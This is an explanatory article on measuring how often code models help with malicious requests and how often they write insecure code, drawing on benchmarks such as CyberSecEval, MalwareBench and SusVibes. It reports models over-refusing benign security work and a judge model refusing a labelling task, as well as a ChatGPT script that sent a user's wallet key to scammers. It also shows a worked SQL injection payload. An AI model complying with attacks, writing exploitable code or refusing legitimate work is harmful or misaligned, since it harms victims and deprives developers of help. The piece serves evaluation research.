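# Compliance with malicious requests and insecure code generation as separate safety properties of code models

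## What are the two properties?

Large language models now write a good deal of the world's software from developers' descriptions in ordinary language. Some of these models are general chatbots, and others are code-specialised models, trained further on large amounts of source code. Meta's Code Llama, built on its general model Llama 2, is an early example of the second kind. Both kinds can cause security problems in two different ways, which two requests to the same model can illustrate.

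A code model should decline a request such as "write a keylogger that hides from the user". A keylogger records every key a person presses, and attackers use it to collect passwords as victims type them. Keylogging has its own entry, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1056.001 Keylogging*, which follows the numbering of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting hold of credentials, and a technique as the way of doing it. Developers try to make models decline malicious requests through refusal training, which teaches them to turn down requests for harmful help while still answering ordinary ones.

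Now suppose someone else types "write a login page backed by a database". The request is harmless, and a model that refused it would be useless as a coding assistant. Any danger would come from security flaws in the code the model writes.

### How a login page goes wrong

A login page has to look up the visitor in a table of users. Here is one way to write the lookup in Python, with the query itself in SQL, the standard language for databases:

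```python
query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
         "' AND pw_hash = '" + pw_hash + "'")
row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

The variable `name` holds whatever the visitor typed into the form, and `pw_hash` holds a scrambled version of the password. If the database finds a matching row, the page lets the visitor in. A developer who tests the code with a correct password and then a wrong one will see it behave correctly both times.

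But a visitor can also type `alice' --` as a name. The program pastes that text into the query, and the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND pw_hash = '...'
```

The quotation mark after `alice` ends the name early, and most databases treat everything after two hyphens as a comment, so the password check is removed and the visitor gets into Alice's account. This is called SQL injection. The consequences listed in MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry for it, include connecting as another user without knowing the password and reading, changing or deleting the data.

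The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one:

```python
row = db.execute(
    "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND pw_hash = ?",
    (name, pw_hash)).fetchone()
```

Programmers call this a parameterised query. The developer defines the SQL first and passes the values separately. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, explains that this lets the database always distinguish code from data. The text `alice' --` is now treated as a username, and it matches nobody. "Safe" here means only safe against injection. A real login page needs other protections, such as a better way of storing passwords, and a model can get any of them wrong.

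The number 89 comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, MITRE's numbered catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of entries at 943. SQL injection is one of the most common and most damaging, and ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The pasted-together query is a weakness wherever it appears, and it becomes a vulnerability once the page is live and strangers can reach the form.

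### The definitions

Malicious-request compliance is how often a model gives usable help when someone asks for malware, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a system) or another attack. The insecure-code rate is how often the code a model writes for an ordinary request contains a security weakness. A lower rate is better for both.

The insecure-code rate is the share of replies containing code in which the code has a weakness. If a model receives 100 harmless requests, refuses 40, and writes code for the other 60, with a weakness in 15, its insecure-code rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Dividing by all 100 requests would give 15% and reward the model for refusing, since a reply without code can't contain a weakness. The 40 refusals are a different kind of failure, called false refusals when the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one.

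Studies also differ on what counts as help with a malicious request. Liu and colleagues count both malicious code and explanations that would assist an attack. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review of thirteen public sets of malicious coding prompts, Young and Moody (2026) count only requests for software that would run. They put "explain how a keylogger works" in a separate category from a request to write one in Python, because code-specialised models that nearly always refuse the explanation are more willing to write the program.

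The definitions don't imply any relationship between the two rates. A model could refuse every request for a keylogger and still write login code that inserts usernames directly into SQL queries, which leaves it open to injection. Another model could write secure login pages for honest developers but also write well-made malware for anyone who asks. Measurement is needed to tell whether real models tend to be good or bad at both.

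### Where they differ

In the keylogger case, the person asking has bad intent, whereas in the login-page case nobody does until an attacker comes along. Intent matters because the code alone often doesn't show whether a request is malicious. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, give the example of a script that encrypts a home directory, which a careful owner might want for privacy and a ransomware gang for extortion. They conclude that code alone is neither malicious nor benign, so they test models with requests that openly state a bad purpose.

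The victims usually differ as well. A keylogger hurts a third party with no connection to the model. A login page open to injection attacks hurts the developer who asked for it and the people with accounts on the site. I would not rely heavily on this difference as a definition, and not every scheme divides the harm this way. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) puts insecure code suggestions and help with cyberattacks under the same heading, risk to application developers and end users, and keeps "risk to third parties" for offensive capabilities such as automated phishing.

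A model should decline the keylogger request but answer the login-page request well, and declining the second would be a failure. These are very different tasks. Declining takes one judgement about what the person wants, while writing a safe page takes knowledge of many specific pitfalls, applied wherever one could occur in the program. Refusal training provides little of this knowledge. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Python program that loads a settings file in YAML format, which should call `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`.

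Evaluators therefore score different things for the two properties. For malicious requests, they mostly score whether the model agrees or refuses, though a model that agrees and then produces a useless keylogger has not given usable help. Replies vary too much for a simple rule to sort them, so evaluators commonly use a judge model, a second language model that reads each reply and classifies it as harmful or a refusal. For ordinary requests, they score the code, often with a static analyser, which looks for weaknesses without running the program. One of its rules might flag any SQL query that a program builds by joining text from a web form. Liu and colleagues use Amazon's CodeGuru analyser for insecure code and a judge model for malicious help.

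*BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split as input-level and output-level risk. A filter can spot the keylogger request before the model writes any code. The login-page request doesn't show whether the page will be safe, so someone has to check the result. Guo and colleagues run suspect code in a sandbox because models that look for vulnerabilities tend to flag safe code.

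The two failures also differ in who can catch them. The person who asked for a keylogger will not report getting one, so the harm can be stopped only by the company running the model, which can filter requests and monitor use, or after that by the victim's own defences. The developer with the login page wants it to be secure and can also review the code, run an analyser or ask a colleague, so there are more chances to stop the harm. Developers don't always take these steps, and testing the page only by logging in would not reveal the hole in the example above.

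### Intent and output

The two requests are the obvious pairings of intent and output, but there are two others. Code is harmful by purpose if it does harm when it works as written, and harmful by defect if it does a legitimate job but leaves an opening for an attacker.

| | Output harmful by purpose | Output harmful by defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious user** | A hidden keylogger for someone who wants other people's passwords | A login function with a deliberate injection hole, for someone who plans to slip it into a shared project |
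| **Benign user** | A trading script that sends its owner's wallet key to a thief | A login page open to SQL injection, for a developer who wanted a working one |

Malicious-request compliance covers the top row, and the insecure-code rate covers the bottom right. Even if the saboteur's login function matches the honest developer's line for line, writing it counts as malicious-request compliance because the saboteur asked for help with an attack. The purpose of real requests is often less clear, and mixed and borderline requests need separate treatment.

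The trading script is a real case, described in *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025). In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token through pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform with no official API. ChatGPT instead used the address of a fraudulent service, and the code sent that service the private key to the user's wallet. The user debugged the script over several rounds, ran it, and lost about $2,500 within half an hour. Scammers had spread documentation for the fake service across sites that programmers use, including GitHub and Stack Exchange.

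Chen and colleagues then tested seven models from 2025 on 1,377 ordinary-looking developer prompts, and between 12.9% and 47.3% of the resulting code contained a malicious address. The newer models therefore still had the problem, but these rates are a poor guide to how often a typical developer would encounter it, because the researchers chose prompts that had already led four earlier models to produce malicious code.

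Neither property fits this case well. The user meant no harm, so refusing the request as malicious would be a mistake, and a search for standard coding weaknesses could miss a script whose main fault is the address it contacts. Young and Moody include Scam2Prompt in their review of refusal tests, even though human reviewers had confirmed that its prompts were benign. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a refusal test.

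### The distinction in the research literature

Young and Moody distinguish refusal evaluation, which tests whether a model declines a request for executable malicious code, from vulnerability evaluation, which tests whether the code it writes for a benign request contains exploitable bugs. Refusal tests address deliberate misuse, using openly malicious prompts and labeling each reply as a refusal or as compliance, while vulnerability tests address accidents, using routine programming tasks and labeling the code, typically with a CWE number. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which covers AI in general, similarly puts the generation of malicious code under malicious use and the production of incorrect code under malfunctions.

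Researchers still confuse the two properties. Young and Moody found that many benchmarks with "code security" in their description test only whether a model avoids vulnerabilities on benign prompts. They excluded RealSec-bench from their review for this reason, but *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) lists it among benchmarks for malicious code. Young and Moody also disagreed with each other when they read candidate papers in full to decide which to include, and every disagreement was about which property a benchmark measured.

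Researchers measured both properties before these terms were in use. In December 2023, Bhatt and colleagues at Meta released CyberSecEval, which tested whether seven models wrote insecure code and whether they helped with cyberattacks. It used different prompts and grading methods for the two tests and reported the scores separately, so readers could compare a model's standing on each.

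## How is willingness to write malicious code measured?

Measuring compliance with malicious requests is hard because evaluators must choose the requests and decide what counts as help. The cyberattack half of CyberSecEval is one example of how to do both.

### CyberSecEval's cyberattack test

Bhatt and colleagues treat a reply as helpful to an attacker if it deals directly with the request and contributes significantly to carrying it out. Code can meet this standard, and so can advice that would help someone build an attack.

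Security professionals who specialise in attacks wrote a spreadsheet of sentence fragments. Some fragments introduce the person asking ("As a security analyst"), others set the task ("write code that"), and the rest describe techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as "scans network ports to identify open services" (finding out what kinds of connection a computer will accept). The researchers joined the fragments in every possible combination and had a language model, Llama-70b-chat, rewrite the results to make them more varied and complex. The final set has 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories, which range from reconnaissance at the start of an attack to exfiltration, the removal of stolen data.

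Scoring a model takes four steps:

1. The model answers every prompt three times, which gives 3,000 replies.
2. A pattern matcher looks for the typical wording of a refusal, and any reply that contains it counts as a refusal.
3. Llama-70b-chat takes each remaining reply and spells out what it would mean for an attack. Another judge model, CodeLlama-13b, reads the reply with this commentary and decides whether the reply is malicious.
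4. The number of malicious replies, divided by all 3,000, is the model's compliance rate.

A model with 1,200 malicious replies would therefore score 40%. The seven models that Bhatt and colleagues tested in 2023 averaged 52%.

The Code Llama models helped more often than the general Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that Code Llama may have had less safety training, but also that it was better at programming and so more able to do what the prompts asked. If the second explanation is right, the rate of helpful responses measures skill as well as willingness. A model that agrees to write a keylogger but produces nonsense counts as harmless, and its score could get worse later only because it had become better at coding.

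Some later tests measure willingness separately from whether the code works. JAWS-Bench, one of the collections in Young and Moody's review, tests models as coding agents, which can edit files and run commands by themselves. It scores whether the agent accepts a request and whether the resulting code runs. On its text-only requests, the agents accepted 61% of attacks on average, but only 27% ran from start to finish. The 61% is closer to a measure of willingness, and the 27% to a measure of the harm an unskilled attacker could do with the code.

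### How often the judging is wrong

Bhatt and colleagues checked their scoring by reading 465 randomly chosen replies themselves. They found that 94% of the replies marked as malicious would have helped an attacker (precision), and that the scoring caught 84% of the replies that would have helped (recall). At these rates, missed cases outnumber false alarms, so the published compliance figures are probably somewhat low. If both percentages hold for the whole test, a measured compliance rate of 52% corresponds to a true rate of about 58% (52 × 0.94 ÷ 0.84).

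These results may not hold for every model. If the 465 replies were split evenly among the seven models, each would have about 66, too few to show whether the judges score some models' styles of answering more harshly than others. Both judges also came from the same Llama families as most of the models under test. Young and Moody recommend a panel of judges from different companies, because a model can be biased when it evaluates text like its own.

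### False refusals

Bhatt and colleagues set out to test openly malicious requests, but some of their prompts don't clearly describe a crime. A security analyst who wants to know which ports are open on a network, for instance, is usually doing ordinary work, and a model should help. The models refused most often when asked for help with evasion (hiding on a compromised machine) or execution (running the attacker's code there). They were more helpful with finding and surveying machines on a network, where the purpose was more ambiguous. Some of the help counted in the 52% was probably help that a good assistant should give.

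Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *CyberSecEval 2* that many such prompts, including ones about port scanning, could be read as either safe or unsafe. They therefore added a second measurement, the false refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts that a model wrongly refuses. They wrote a new set of benign prompts for it, on cybersecurity topics including defence, that a model might mistake for malicious ones.

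A compliance rate means little without the refusal rate on benign requests. A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of 0%, the best possible score, but is useless. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of malicious requests, but one refuses 2% of the benign set and the other refuses 50%. The first model distinguishes malicious requests from benign ones fairly well, while the second refuses mostly on the basis of subject. The second would be a poor choice for a company's security team because it would refuse much of the team's legitimate work.

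Bhatt and colleagues observed that training a model to reject unsafe prompts can make it reject benign ones too. The trade-off they measured in 2024 was small, though, and many of the models answered borderline prompts while still rejecting most requests for help with attacks.

The false refusal rate depends on the choice of prompts as much as the compliance rate does. Almost any model would have a rate close to zero on requests for sorting functions. Bhatt and colleagues chose prompts that resemble attacks, so their rate gives some indication of how a model responds to security professionals, but it will overstate how often the model refuses an ordinary web developer.

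### Thirteen collections of prompts

CyberSecEval was an early benchmark of this kind, and many now exist. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen prompt collections after a literature search in May 2026. The smallest, JailbreakBench, has 100 prompts, only about ten of which concern malware or hacking. The largest, CySecBench, has 12,662 prompts, generated with OpenAI's models.

The collections also divide up the subject in incompatible ways. CyberSecEval follows the stages of an attack, so a single piece of spyware could fall under several of its headings. RMCBench sorts its prompts by kind of malware, such as worms and ransomware. MalwareBench goes by what the code does, and AdvBench has no formal categories at all. CIRCLE covers something narrower, requests for a model with a built-in code interpreter to run programs that use up the processor, memory or disk. The refusal rates reported for four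 of these collections differ enormously:

| Collection | Prompts | Categories | Reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 | None | Near 100% for models with safety training |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 | 11 kinds of malware | 28.71% on average, for 11 models |
| MalwareBench (2025) | 3,520, built from 320 requests | 29 functions in 6 domains | 60.93% on average for the 320 requests, for 29 models |
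| CIRCLE (2025) | 1,260 | 3 kinds of resource exhaustion | 7.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.5% for GPT-4.1 |

The last row covers requests to fill up the memory of a sandbox that belongs to the model's own provider. This is a much milder offence than writing ransomware, and a model might reasonably leave the provider to set the limits, so the row doesn't show that o4-mini would comply with nine in ten requests for ransomware. Young and Moody don't average the collections' refusal rates because the prompts and judging methods differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

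Merging all the category schemes into one list produced 22 types of malicious code. Some of these types, including attacks on firmware, hardware and the software supply chain, appear in few of the existing prompts. A high refusal rate on any of the collections is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse requests of those types.

### Do the judges agree with each other?

None of the thirteen collections comes with a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels, which Young and Moody consider the clearest gap in current practice. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree when they sort the same items into categories, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The formula is

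κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement between pairs of raters and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

When pairs of raters label replies as refusals or compliance and agree 90% of the time, their kappa depends on how common refusals are. If half of the labels are "refusal", raters guessing at random would agree half the time, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8, which is a good result. But if 90% of the labels are "refusal", random raters would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. The newest models refuse about nine in ten malicious requests in some tests, so evaluators who start reporting kappa should expect some low values and should publish the raw agreement next to them.

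Young and Moody also complain that the field lacks human labels for checking judge models, which seems slightly too harsh. Bhatt and colleagues had their 465 hand-checked replies, and MalwareBench used three annotators to grade 300 replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched those grades about 80% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B about 69% and GPT-4o-mini about 67%. Neither check includes a measure of how much the human readers agreed with each other, so nobody can tell how much of GPT-4o's roughly 20% disagreement is its own error and how much comes from replies that experts would also dispute.

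The measured result can depend more on the choice of judge than on the choice of model. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* cites an example from research on whether models' written reasoning is faithful, where three methods of classifying the same texts from twelve models gave rates that differed by up to 30.6 percentage points. An error that large would hide most of the differences between models that refusal tests are meant to find.

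### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Many prompt collections mix requests for malicious programs with requests for explanations. Young and Moody keep the two apart, and *A Validated Prompt Bank* argues for this separation. An attacker can run a finished program straight away but needs skill to apply an explanation. Explanations also have many more legitimate uses, since defenders, students and researchers all depend on open discussion of how attacks work. A model that explains keyloggers but won't write one has a very different safety profile from a model that does the reverse, yet the two could have the same overall refusal rate.

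In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five judge models from five companies label each of 6,675 prompts from eight collections as a request for code or for knowledge, and took the majority label. This produced 4,748 code prompts, 1,923 knowledge prompts and four on which no label won three votes. Pairs of judges agreed about 90% of the time. Chance would produce about 59% agreement, because roughly seven in ten labels were "code", so kappa is 0.767, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

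One of the judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as served by Young and Moody's provider, returned a content-policy refusal for 123 of the prompts, even though it was only asked to label them. Young and Moody excluded these prompts when they calculated kappa.

The new bank expands an earlier one of 3,133 prompts, for which another panel of five judges reached a kappa of 0.876. The panels had one model in common, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, and used successive versions of another, Zhipu AI's GLM. They chose the same label for 94.45% of the shared prompts. This is good evidence that the distinction is reasonably clear, at least to language models, which might all share the same blind spots. But these figures, which concern what kind of output a request calls for, don't measure how well judges agree on whether a reply is a refusal, so the gap in the thirteen collections remains.

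The labels show how much the mixture of code and knowledge requests can distort a refusal rate. All 473 prompts in RMCBench were labelled as requests for code, compared with 702 of the 1,820 taken from CySecBench and 123 of the 520 in AdvBench. A model that refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 50% of code requests would therefore refuse 50% of RMCBench, about 78% of the CySecBench selection and about 84% of AdvBench.

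About a fifth of the bank's code prompts (971) are benign ones from Scam2Prompt, so I would filter them out before using the bank to rank models.

It is less certain how closely real models resemble the imaginary one. Young and Moody report that in a companion study of thirteen code-specialised models, every model refused knowledge requests more often than code requests, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The model with the 71.8-point gap can have refused at most 28.2% of the code requests, since it can't have refused more than 100% of the knowledge requests. If this result holds up, it is worrying, because these models would be stricter about the less dangerous kind of help.

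But Young and Moody's review described the study as unpublished, and it still appears to be unpublished in December 2026, so outsiders can't see which models had the large gaps or how the replies were judged. Part of the gap could also reflect stricter refusals on other subjects rather than special leniency towards code. All of the knowledge prompts in the first version of the bank, which Young and Moody prepared for the companion study, come from AdvBench, which also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation.

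### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026

The average refusal rate of 60.93% in MalwareBench's 2025 test is a reasonable summary of how models handled the 320 requests as first written. The rate fell to 39.92% when the researchers used adversarial rewordings. Young and Moody describe the panel of 29 models as ranging from leading commercial chatbots to small, older code models, with between 350 million and 671 billion parameters. An average over such a varied group depends heavily on which models are included and is a poor guide to how any one model behaves.

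More recent figures come from system cards, the documents in which AI developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers both compliance and false refusals. Anthropic tested the model in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 61 malicious requests and 61 dual-use or benign ones, running each ten times. The malicious set includes requests for malware, code to overwhelm websites with traffic, and software to monitor people without their consent.

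| Model | Dual-use and benign requests assisted | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |

All four models distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones well. Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and assisted with the most legitimate ones, which fits the trade-off described in CyberSecEval 2. The trade-off isn't strict, however, since Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and assisted with more legitimate ones. When it introduced Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

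Compliance in these results is about a fifth of the 52% measured in 2023. Models probably have improved a lot, but the drop doesn't show by how much, because the tests define a good answer differently. Anthropic lists running network reconnaissance tools among the requests that Claude should help with, while CyberSecEval's scoring penalizes help with a port scan. A model could therefore do better on one test and worse on the other just by changing how it responds to such requests.

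The small differences in the table also deserve little weight. Each of the 61 malicious prompts is worth 1.6 points, so the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on these requests amounts to about four prompts. Repeating a prompt ten times shows how consistently a model responds to it, but adds no new kinds of request. The ranking also changes with the setting. Mythos 5.1 ranked ahead of Opus 5 in the Claude Code results, but in a separate test of 112 harmful tasks in which the model operated a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. Anthropic's broader audit of the models' behaviour also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse.

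Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on November 9, so the September figures are one release behind. They also describe the model without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. For Fable, the public version, these include classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests. Anthropic expected the Fable 5.1 classifiers to keep blocking some benign and borderline uses too, so the public has probably met more refusals of both kinds than the table shows.

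## How is the tendency to write vulnerable code measured?

To measure how secure a model's code is when an honest developer asks for something like a login page, which a refusal rate doesn't show, evaluators need ordinary requests that tend to produce weaknesses and a way to find those weaknesses in the replies. The insecure-coding half of CyberSecEval uses one tool for both.

### CyberSecEval's insecure-code test

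Bhatt and colleagues wrote a static analyser called the Insecure Code Detector. It has 189 rules, each describing a risky pattern, and together they cover 50 CWE entries in eight programming languages. For example, a rule can flag every call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits into the space reserved for it. Such a rule finds bad practice rather than proven vulnerabilities, because some flagged calls will only ever copy text that fits.

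The test has four steps:

1. The detector searches a large body of open-source code for lines that match a rule.
2. The researchers turn these matches into two kinds of prompt. An autocomplete prompt consists of the ten lines before the risky one. For an instruction prompt, a language model reads the risky line and the code around it and writes a request for similar code, such as "Write me code to parse a CSV file in C".
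3. The model under test continues the code or carries out the instruction.
4. The detector searches the reply, which passes if no rule matches.

The overall score is the pass rate:

pass rate = (P_a + P_i) / (N_a + N_i)

Here N_a and N_i are the numbers of autocomplete and instruction prompts, and P_a and P_i are the numbers of replies to each that pass. The seven models in the 2023 study passed about 70% of the time on average, so the detector found a weakness in about 30% of their replies.

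Bhatt and colleagues checked the detector against 50 hand-labelled replies in each language and found a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Applying the same correction as for the cyberattack test raises the measured 30% to about 36% (30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79).

Even the corrected figure doesn't represent everyday programming. Every prompt comes from a place where a human programmer had already written something risky, so the test concentrates on situations where mistakes are likely. It also misses any mistake that the 189 rules don't describe, since the same rules are used to choose the prompts and grade the replies. A missing permission check, for example, is hard to express as a pattern because the fault is the absence of code.

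A more serious problem with the formula is that any reply without a detected weakness passes, even if it is nonsense or contains no code. In the earlier example, the model that refused 40 of 100 harmless requests would have a pass rate of 85%, although a quarter of the code it wrote was insecure.

Bhatt and colleagues knew that unusable code could pass the security test, so they added a quality score based on BLEU, which here measures how closely the model's code matches the original human code. Models with higher quality scores tended to have lower pass rates. The researchers suggested that models which are better at learning from their training data also learn more of its insecure habits. That may be right, but the pass-rate formula could produce some of the same pattern without this effect, because the detector finds fewer flaws in a weaker model's broken code.

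*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reused the detector from the 2023 study to grade code in eight languages, and again counted a program as secure if none of the detector's rules matched.

### Static analysis and executed tests

Static analysis can check thousands of replies without anyone writing a test for each, and some analysers can handle fragments that would not run by themselves. But the results depend heavily on each analyser's rules. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) ran three widely used analysers on the same programs, written by a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with extra training in secure coding. CodeQL found no weakness in 98.8% of the programs, compared with 74.8% for Bandit and 65.4% for Bearer. Much of the difference comes from what each analyser looks for. Bearer flagged broken or risky cryptography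 200 times, while CodeQL found few weaknesses of any kind.

Dai and colleagues also read 44 programs by hand. Each of the three analysers had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. The researchers also tried two language models as judges, but these had a false positive rate of nearly 50%. One flagged a program for leaking sensitive information through its logs, but the program kept no logs.

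The alternative is to run the program and attack it. For the login page in the first section, a test could submit `alice' --` as the username with a wrong password. If the page lets the visitor in, that proves it is vulnerable. If the attack fails, some other input may still work. As Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, such tests can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot rule one out. Rates from executed tests are therefore minimum estimates of how much of the code is insecure, provided the tests are sound.

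Some security tests can pass code that is still vulnerable. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the tests behind several benchmarks. One test was meant to check that a program protects a file from deletion, but it checked for the expected error message and not for the file. They also rejected the tests in a large public collection of known vulnerabilities because many searched the source code for particular words, so a programmer could pass some of them by adding a comment. For their own benchmark, they pasted the lines of the fix into each vulnerable program as comments and kept the task only if the program still failed the security test.

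Tests that run the code also take much more work to prepare. Someone has to write an attack for each task, and the program has to build and start before the attack can begin, so benchmarks that use these tests usually have a few hundred tasks at most.

### Scoring function and security together

A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so it would pass a test of security alone. Evaluators can therefore test each reply for both function and security. The secure-and-working rate is the share of all benign requests whose replies pass both tests. Refusals, empty replies and broken programs count as failures.

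Several benchmarks use this measure. According to *MACGen* (2026), CWEval has 119 code completion tasks in five languages, and BaxBench has 392 tasks (28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks) in which a model writes the server side of a web application. Both test a model's ability to write fairly small, self-contained programs. SusVibes is closer to how developers now use coding agents, since each task is to add a feature to a large existing project.

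Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built SusVibes from changes to open-source Python projects in which developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. For each change, they took the version before the fix, removed the feature that contained the vulnerability, and had an AI agent write a request for the missing feature. The agent under test has to write the feature again. The project's older functional tests check whether the new code works, and the security tests added with the fix check whether it has the same vulnerability. They kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both.

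The benchmark has 186 tasks and covers 79 types of weakness. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, the agent SWE-agent produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and secure, working code for 11.8%. The two figures are related in a simple way:

secure-and-working rate = share of tasks with working code × share of the working code that is secure

SWE-agent's code worked 57.0% of the time, and about 20.7% of that working code was secure, so 11.8% of its code was both working and secure. The other 79.3% of the working code was vulnerable, and a user who only tried out the feature would have accepted it. One example was a password check for the web framework Django. It returned immediately in cases where the secure version runs a dummy password check, and an attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist.

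A model's secure-and-working rate is the share of tasks it solves multiplied by the share of those solutions that are secure, so a model can raise it just by solving more tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks in SWE-agent as Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.1% against 18.3%), and its secure-and-working rate also doubled, from 6.5% to 12.9%. To separate security from skill, Zhao and colleagues looked only at tasks that all four of their models had solved. Averaged over three agents, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions to these tasks were secure, but only 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's were. This comparison is fairer but uses little data, since Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37 tasks with any agent.

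The secure-and-working rate gives no credit to a program that fails even one functional test, however easy the fault is to fix. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a second score, SAFE, which gives partial credit to programs without detected vulnerabilities, based on the share of functional tests they pass. The secure-and-working rate is easier to interpret, and most recent benchmarks use it.

### Audits of secure-coding methods

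Measuring security and function separately has led researchers to overestimate methods for making models write safer code. Many of these methods had good results when their inventors counted weaknesses on one set of tasks and tested whether the code worked on another. Two studies from 2026 tested both on the same code.

In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues audited three well-known methods for generating secure code (*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*). SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt. SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure code. PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write a program, scans it for weaknesses, repairs it, and turns the repaired program into a better prompt. It repeats this cycle until the scan finds nothing or it reaches a limit. The audit used CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks with unit tests (small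 automatic checks) for both function and security.

| Method | CodeQL found no weakness | Bandit found no weakness | Passed unit tests for function and security | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL's figures are 7 to 22 times as high as those from the unit tests. In the clearest case, CodeQL flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's programs, so at least 58.5% of them were broken but passed as secure.

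Tessa and colleagues also give a stricter "consensus" rate, the share of programs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, a GPT-4o judge and the unit tests. It is 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These figures can't be right as described, because each is higher than the rate for the unit tests alone, which every program counted in the consensus rate must also pass. The unit-test rates are therefore safer to use, though the conclusion that the analysers greatly overstate security holds with either set of numbers.

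The audit also tested whether the methods still work when prompts are worded differently. Rewriting a prompt's comments as a beginner's informal questions lowered SVEN's CodeQL security score by about 9 points from 93.7%. Reversing the security advice in the comments, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", lowered it by 13 points and lowered SafeCoder's from 89.0% to 80.6%. The beginner's questions are the better test, since a model that leaves out validation after being told to is arguably just following instructions. PromSec's score, measured with Bandit, went up under every change, including the insertion of useless code. But when Tessa and colleagues ran the unit tests on the programs PromSec produced with the reversed comments, 70.8% didn't work and only 3.1% were both secure and working.

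These results don't show how much damage the methods did, because the table gives rates only for the treated models. SVEN runs on old, small models. Without SVEN, the largest of them solved only 18.6% of a standard set of short programming problems at the first attempt, so these models would have had a low secure-and-working rate anyway.

Dai and colleagues compared SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+ each with the untreated model. CodeGuard+ changes how the model picks each next word to favour secure code. The tests covered seven models and two collections of more than 1,000 tasks each, though only PromSec could run on the two commercial models. On one collection, PromSec lowered the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's code that was both secure and working from 32.2% to 24.5%. GPT-4o's share didn't change significantly. Most of the methods reduced the share of code that worked, although CodeGuard+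 raised it for three models.

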